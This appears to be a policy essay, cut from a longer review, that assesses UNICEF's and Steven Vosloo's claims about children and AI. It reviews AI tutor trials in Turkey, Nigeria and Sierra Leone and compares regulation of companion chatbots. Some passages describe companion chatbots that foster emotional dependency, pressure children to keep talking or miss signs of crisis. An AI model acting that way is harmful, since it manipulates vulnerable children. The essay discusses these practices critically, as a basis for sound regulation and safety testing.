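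Three raters with doctorates scored each answer out of 30 for clarity, logic, depth, counterarguments and originality, without knowing how it had been produced. People working alone averaged 18.35. Unguided use of ChatGPT added 2.56 points and structured prompting added 7.80. The condition explained 43% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.43), a very large effect for a session of little more than an hour. Participants aged 14 to 18 improved by 51% with guidance, from 13.50 to 20.41, and Gerlich concluded that the young benefited most. However, their gain of 6.91 points was smaller than the average gain, and the percentage is high because their starting score was low.

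Gerlich states in his abstract that unguided use of AI encouraged offloading "without improving reasoning quality", though by his own scores it modestly improved the answers. When Vosloo quoted the sentence, he replaced those four words with an ellipsis.

The evidence for the large effect of structured prompting is also weaker than it looks. Gerlich writes in one place that the order of the tasks varied, and in another that everyone worked alone first, then with unguided ChatGPT, and then with guidance. If the order was fixed, the best answers were also people's third attempts at the same question, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Structured prompting also made participants look for counterarguments, and the raters gave points for those.

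Participants reported their offloading in a single questionnaire after all three tasks, so Gerlich has no separate score for each condition. Those who reported more offloading tended to write weaker answers (r = −0.32). But he never tested anyone later without AI, so the experiment measured the quality of their essays and not what they had learned.

### From Europe to African classrooms

Vosloo inferred from these results that if AI helps people think only when someone guides them, pupils need teachers who can provide that guidance. But many African teachers lack support and subject knowledge, and pupils in a Kenyan study had mostly taught themselves what they knew about AI. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of children cannot read a simple text by the age of 10. Vosloo argued that people in such schools will be tempted to let AI do the work, and that unguided use "may actively deskill students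 and teachers".

Gerlich's experiment supports the value of guidance, at least for writing an essay with ChatGPT. It doesn't support the claim about deskilling, because unguided participants wrote slightly better than they did alone and Gerlich didn't test their skills afterwards. He also recruited partly at universities and AI conferences, and he warns that the results may not hold for people with less digital literacy. Pupils who read poorly may lose more from offloading than his participants did, but they may also gain more if no one else can explain the lesson to them. His study of 150 Europeans writing about democracy doesn't show which matters more.

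Vosloo also compared AI with One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied cheap laptops to children in poorer countries. In one sentence, without figures, he blamed the programme for wasted spending and poor learning outcomes. That is a fair warning to governments that buy devices before they think about teachers. But he needed different evidence for his suggestion that AI could leave pupils less capable than before, because a useless laptop mainly wastes money.

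### Trials of AI tutors in schools

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had extra instructions designed to protect learning. A control group practised without AI. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

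During practice, GPT Base raised pupils' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, without AI, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, because they had used it as a crutch. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users did only about as well as the control group. Duncan and Vosloo quote a teenager in Mexico who had noticed the same trade-off and who said that AI made schoolwork much faster, "but it does worsen my research skills".

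This supports Vosloo's thesis much better than Gerlich's experiment does, because it measures what pupils can do once the AI is gone. It also suggests that some of the guidance can come from software. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, cite a trial in Ghana that supports the same conclusion. Pupils who worked independently with an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week improved much more than pupils without it (an effect size of 0.36).

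De Simone and colleagues ran a trial for the World Bank in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot based on GPT-4. Teachers with three days' training gave the pupils an opening prompt that made the chatbot act as a tutor instead of just supplying answers, and kept them on task.

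A lottery decided which of the interested pupils got a place. On a pencil-and-paper test at the end, the winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year.

The pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Copilot from that of up to 18 additional hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time with a teacher has little effect in groups of this size, which is plausible but untested in the trial. Only 422 of the 657 lottery winners and 337 of the 671 other pupils took the final test, though the effect remained positive when the researchers corrected for the missing pupils. They equate the gains with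 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that partly reflects how little Nigerian pupils learn in an ordinary year.

Vosloo's November article cites one of these researchers, Maria Barron, on the need for more research. It does not mention her trial, although the World Bank had published it six months earlier and it was far more relevant to African classrooms than Gerlich's study.

A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half of the classes used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini chatbot in about half of their normal lessons, and the rest were taught as usual. Teachers in both groups received the same training. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), so the true effect could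 be almost nothing or nearly twice as large. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and administered the tests. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

A year-long study by the Brookings Institution was more pessimistic. It concluded that AI's potential harms to young people's learning and development currently outweigh its benefits, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026). The Turkish results fit that judgement for ordinary chatbots. But the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone give good reason to think that a chatbot set up as a tutor, with a teacher in the room, helps pupils even when they share computers. Neither trial included a group using an ordinary chatbot unsupervised, so it is still unknown whether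 that would harm African pupils as it harmed Turkish ones.

Pupils also benefited unequally when a teacher was in the room. In Nigeria, pupils with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more, and for many of the poorer pupils this was one of their first experiences with a computer. In Sierra Leone, the benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial maths skill. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading is one of the barriers, which would be a serious limitation in a region where most ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text.

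## What Vosloo and UNICEF ask of developers and regulators

In 2023 Vosloo and UNICEF called for research, foresight, transparency and responsible development. Few companies would object to these requests, and it would be hard to show that any company had failed to meet them. By 2025 their requests included age limits, bans, and rules about how a chatbot must behave when a child is in trouble.

### From general appeals to specific demands

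Most of the new requests were for governments. In May 2025 Vosloo and Aptel asked for clear age limits to keep younger children safe, better age assurance (any method of estimating or checking a user's age), and consent rules that older children and their parents can understand. They also wanted limits on persuasive techniques aimed at the young, strong data protection laws, regulatory oversight, ways for families to get redress, and "red lines" where children should not have the technology at all, though they did not say where those lines should be. In cases of doubt, they wanted the precautionary principle to apply, so that children would not get the features in question.

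The July interview on companions ended with recommendations from Samia Firmino and UNICEF. Firmino wanted governments to enforce design codes for products that children use. UNICEF wanted child safety laws to cover companions, and it wanted a ban on any AI system that harms children by manipulating or persuading them.

The recommendations for companies were fewer but more concrete. Vosloo and Aptel said that chatbots must make it obvious to children that they are talking to an AI, and remind them when they seem to forget. They also raised, but did not answer, the question of under what conditions companies should release chatbots whose output they cannot control. In July UNICEF asked for supervised safety training and for guardrails that stop risky conversations and direct children at risk to help. It also asked companies never to intentionally design chatbots to create emotional dependency.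 Firmino added that companies should remove guest access and train even apps meant for adults to deal with children, because children get into them anyway. She also wanted app stores to enforce their existing policies.

Parents and teachers should encourage critical thinking and set boundaries, according to Vosloo and Aptel, but authorities and companies have to support them.

The July requests are easier to enforce than the earlier ones because a regulator can pose as a suicidal teenager and see whether a chatbot offers help. But the word "intentionally" leaves a large loophole in the request about dependency. A company can train a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it and truthfully say it never intended anyone to become dependent.

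In November 2025, UNICEF and a dozen or so other UN offices and partners issued the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, which ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published. They say that AI that mimics human interaction must have built-in safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment, whatever its makers intended. They are more cautious about age checks, saying that states "can consider" requiring them where they are necessary and proportionate.

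### Version 3.0 of the UNICEF guidance

A month later UNICEF published the third version of its recommendations to governments and businesses. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* sets out ten requirements, which in shortened form are:

1. Regulation, oversight and compliance
2. Safety
3. Data protection and privacy
4. Fairness and non-discrimination
5. Transparency, explainability and accountability
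6. Respect for rights through responsible AI practice
7. Children's best interests, development and well-being
8. Inclusion
9. Skills and preparation for an AI world
10. An enabling environment for child-centred AI

Most of these requirements were already among UNICEF's nine from 2021. The main addition is the first, on regulation, which had no separate requirement in the earlier version. Development and well-being was first in 2021 and is now seventh. UNICEF also used to ask governments and businesses to learn about AI and children's rights, and now it asks them instead to respect those rights in practice. UNICEF doesn't say that the order is a ranking, but the changes fit the move from raising awareness to demanding oversight.

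The new material covers AI companions, AI-generated sexual abuse images, environmental damage, armed conflict, and the supply chain behind AI, including child labour and training data that contain illegal material. Vosloo left warfare and sexual abuse out of his 2023 article, but both are now part of UNICEF's standard advice. The advice also now includes some of the benefits, such as support for learning and better access for disabled children.

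UNICEF lists emotional dependency on AI companions among the new risks and acknowledges that little is known about AI's medium- and long-term effects on children. The third requirement covers the data a system collects from children, and the new supply-chain material covers the data developers use to train it.

Vosloo was a named author of the 2020 draft, and he and Aptel announced the update in May 2025. But Version 3.0 is an institutional text, so it would be wrong to treat the ten requirements as Vosloo's personal programme. The text drew on an expert group, a consultation, peer review and a UNICEF study in twelve countries. The expert group listed on UNICEF's *AI for children* has 16 members, including a public policy director at Microsoft and Virginia Dignum, another author of the 2020 draft.

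### A companion app open to a 13-year-old

Requirements as broad as "safety" are hard to judge without an example. Suppose a company offers a companion app to anyone who claims to be at least 13. Olunrewaju reports in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that most terms of service set the minimum age at 13, and that many providers rely mainly on users to declare their age. A 13-year-old girl talks to the app every evening, mostly about school. One night she writes that she has stopped eating.

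The safety requirement gives the company work to do long before that message. In its July recommendations, UNICEF calls for training and guardrails that let the chatbot recognise the risk and direct her to help. The joint statement also calls for tests on situations specific to children, including adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make the safeguards fail. The company would therefore pay testers to pose as children, as Firmino did, but before the launch. The safeguards against attachment also apply on evenings when nothing is wrong. If the girl says goodnight, the chatbot shouldn't make her feel guilty for leaving.

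Her message is also health data. The joint statement tells companies to collect only the data they need and to protect children from commercial exploitation of their data, including training models on it without consent. The app has to process the message to answer it, and may have to keep a record to notice that she has said the same thing three times in a week, but it doesn't need the message for advertising. Companies sell companions partly on how well they remember their users, so a strict limit on data would make the product less attractive, while a looser one would leave the company with an intimate record of her life.

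The statement also requires informed consent from a parent or caregiver before a company processes a child's data, and defines a child as anyone under 18. That is reasonable for most 13-year-olds, but a 17-year-old who wants advice about a violent father might have to ask him for permission. Vosloo and Aptel's proposal to involve both older children and their parents has a similar problem, and neither text resolves it.

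To be transparent, the company should label its chatbot as AI, explain to the girl in plain language what happens to her messages, and let her report the chatbot if it behaves badly. She may well ask the chatbot whether their conversations are private. *AI chatbots and companions*, from SickKids, the children's hospital in Toronto, warns that chatbots' descriptions of data collection do not always match the companies' official policies. It also notes that children have trouble understanding data collection, which limits their ability to consent. So the company must check its chatbot's answers about privacy as well as its written policy.

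A company is supposed to use a child rights impact assessment to consider these problems together before a child encounters them. In 2025, UNICEF published a toolbox for these assessments, with step-by-step guidance and a spreadsheet for identifying risks. For this app, someone in the company would have to weigh the value of a long memory against the girl's privacy, and the value of open access against the chance that she is really nine, and write down an answer.

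The weakness is that the company assesses itself. The joint statement asks governments to make their assessments public, but it tells companies only to carry out regular audits and assessments and doesn't explicitly require them to publish the results. A company could comply fully and still publish nothing, like those Firmino reviewed.

### Laws in force by late 2026

In its June 2026 brief on AI companions, UNICEF compared regulation in six jurisdictions as of May. It noted that few jurisdictions had adopted measures specific to chatbots, and it urged governments to move from reacting to harm to preventing it. It also published separate recommendations for companies, but warned against using them as a checklist for complying with national law.

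UNICEF's model for a ban on manipulation is the European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. UNICEF's request is broader because it would also cover ordinary persuasion that causes harm.

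If the companion in the example begs the girl to stay each night, a regulator would have to show that this is likely to harm her significantly, which would not be easy because the research on dependency is mixed. The Act protects children better from a chatbot that persuades them to hurt themselves than from one that gradually takes up their evenings.

California's law on AI companions, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the online guide Child AI Safeguards, it requires operators to monitor conversations for suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and filter explicit content for minors. This comes close to what UNICEF asked for in July 2025, but the monitoring might miss a girl who has stopped eating and has not mentioned suicide.

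Australia has focused on making companies answer questions. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, introduced rules in September 2025 for chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexual conversations. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called such chatbots a "clear and present danger" to children, according to The Star's *AI chatbots are ‘clear danger’ to kids, Australian watchdog says* (2025). In October she sent legal notices to the owner of Character.AI and three competitors, requiring them to explain how they protect children. Companies that don't report face fines of up to A$825,000 a day, according to The Star's *Australia tells AI chatbot companies to detail child protection steps* (2025).

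The answers were poor. Digital Watch's *Australian regulator warns AI companions expose children to serious online risks* reports that the services lacked robust safeguards against sexually explicit material and the generation of child abuse content, and that most relied on users to state their own age. Firmino had to test such apps from the outside, but a regulator that can fine companies can ask them directly. This is the best argument for making transparency a legal duty.

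Olunrewaju writes that the frameworks in Australia, the United Kingdom, California and New York generally protect users by regulating specific categories of chatbot output. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that this misses the core of the problem. An age limit that applies only to features designed for sexual interaction may not cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, although people use them as companions too. The article locates the harm in design, for example in chatbots that claim to have emotions or that prolong conversations.

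The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for state legislators, similarly recommends a new bill that targets design features rather than content, and a review of the law's effects once it is in force. UNICEF's request for safeguards against emotional attachment would fit such a law well. Existing laws give it much less support, as they are better at dealing with sexual or suicidal conversations than with pleasant ones that go on indefinitely.

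UNICEF does not think governments have done enough. On 1 December 2026 its head, Catherine Russell, called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026).

### Age checks and privacy

Protecting children usually requires finding out which users are children, which means collecting information about everyone. In July 2026 UNICEF discussed this problem with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) summarises the meeting without attributing remarks to anyone. Participants saw age assurance as a precondition for many other protections, but they objected to using biometrics or credit cards and to collecting more data, and asked who should lead the development of better methods. Companies have an interest in describing age checks as difficult, but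 they are right that scanning a child's face can conflict with protecting the child's privacy.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes age checks on all users. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), it recommends parental controls and a "child flag", a signal that marks a user as a child so that services can treat that user differently. Adults would then not have to prove their age. But if parents have to set the flag, it doesn't help children whose parents don't know it exists, and most parents in UNICEF's ten-country survey had never used AI.

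Companies could resolve part of the dispute by no longer tying every safeguard to age. A chatbot can tell all its users that it is an AI, refer anyone in a crisis to help, and let everyone leave without making them feel guilty, and adults would lose little. Participants in UNICEF's workshop also raised the idea of minimum protections across all products that children use, though they warned that stronger guardrails can make a product worse for adults. Sexual role-play would still require an age check, because the law allows it for adults and a company can't keep children away from it without some idea of who its users are. Checking age only on services that offer it would affect far fewer services and fit the joint statement's condition that age assurance be necessary and proportionate.

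### Precaution and access

The problem with Vosloo and Aptel's rule for cases of doubt is that nearly everything about children and chatbots is in doubt. Taken literally, the rule would have kept AI tutors out of the classrooms in Nigeria and Sierra Leone where pupils later learned more with them. It could also keep information from a teenager who has nobody else to ask. Some of the workshop's participants complained that bans and other safety measures often overlook children's rights to information and participation. ITIF rejects both a ban on chatbots for all minors and legal time limits.

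In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Motion*, its review of AI regulation, UNICEF argues that waiting to regulate also carries risks, because AI's effects on children may be harder to undo than to prevent. It admits that nobody can yet tell which regulatory approach protects children best. According to MLex's *AI, social media firms should prioritize child safety in product design* (2026), a UN brief from August 2026 also argued against "wait-and-see" regulation and asked governments to include children's rights from the outset.

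The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Vosloo and Aptel wrote about withholding "aspects of the technologies", not chatbots as a whole. The joint statement likewise says that restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and must not cut children off from information suitable for their age. A government could block sexual role-play and unprompted late-night messages for 13-year-olds and still let them use a homework tutor. But Vosloo and Aptel don't say how much doubt justifies withholding a feature under their precautionary rule, or what evidence would persuade them to restore it, so a cautious regulator could use the rule to justify almost any restriction.

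### Restrictions and habits

UNICEF's American partner, UNICEF USA, raises an objection in *Restrictions Alone Won't Keep Kids Safe Online. Here's What Research Says Might* (2026). It argues for digital literacy led by parents and suggests that habits may do more for a child's safety than any rule. Children do get around age limits, and a child who has learned to doubt a chatbot can use that skill on the next app.

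Habits of scepticism also have limits. A sceptical child still can't tell what a company does with her messages, and she is least likely to be sceptical when she most needs someone to talk to. Vosloo and Aptel asked for both rules for companies and help for parents, and the American article's title is critical only of restrictions "alone".

### Voluntary guidance

Unlike the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds the states that ratified it, UNICEF's guidance is not legally binding, so a company can ignore all ten requirements without being fined. UNICEF can point to some influence. Its *Growing up in an AI world* reports that Scotland's government formally adopted the earlier guidance as part of its national AI strategy, though that does not by itself change how chatbots behave. Eight case studies also describe how governments and businesses tried out the guidance.

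UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* says that "organisational will" separates companies that design for children from those that merely recognise them among their users, and that the first steps need no new budget. Participants in UNICEF's workshop disagreed, listing time, money, expertise and pressure to launch products as major barriers. Some said that companies had too little incentive to test for child safety before a launch, because testing delays the product and may create legal risks. Publishing the results can expose a company to lawsuits, so the companies that are most open about them may face the greatest legal risk.

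An outside test that every company has to pass might fix that, though good will won't. Participants suggested a credible label or certificate for safer products, and UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) backs a global system of independent evaluation that puts children first. A label would help parents choose between companions, but it would do little about the companies with the worst products, which have no reason to apply for one. For those companies, the Australian method of compulsory questions and daily fines looks more promising.
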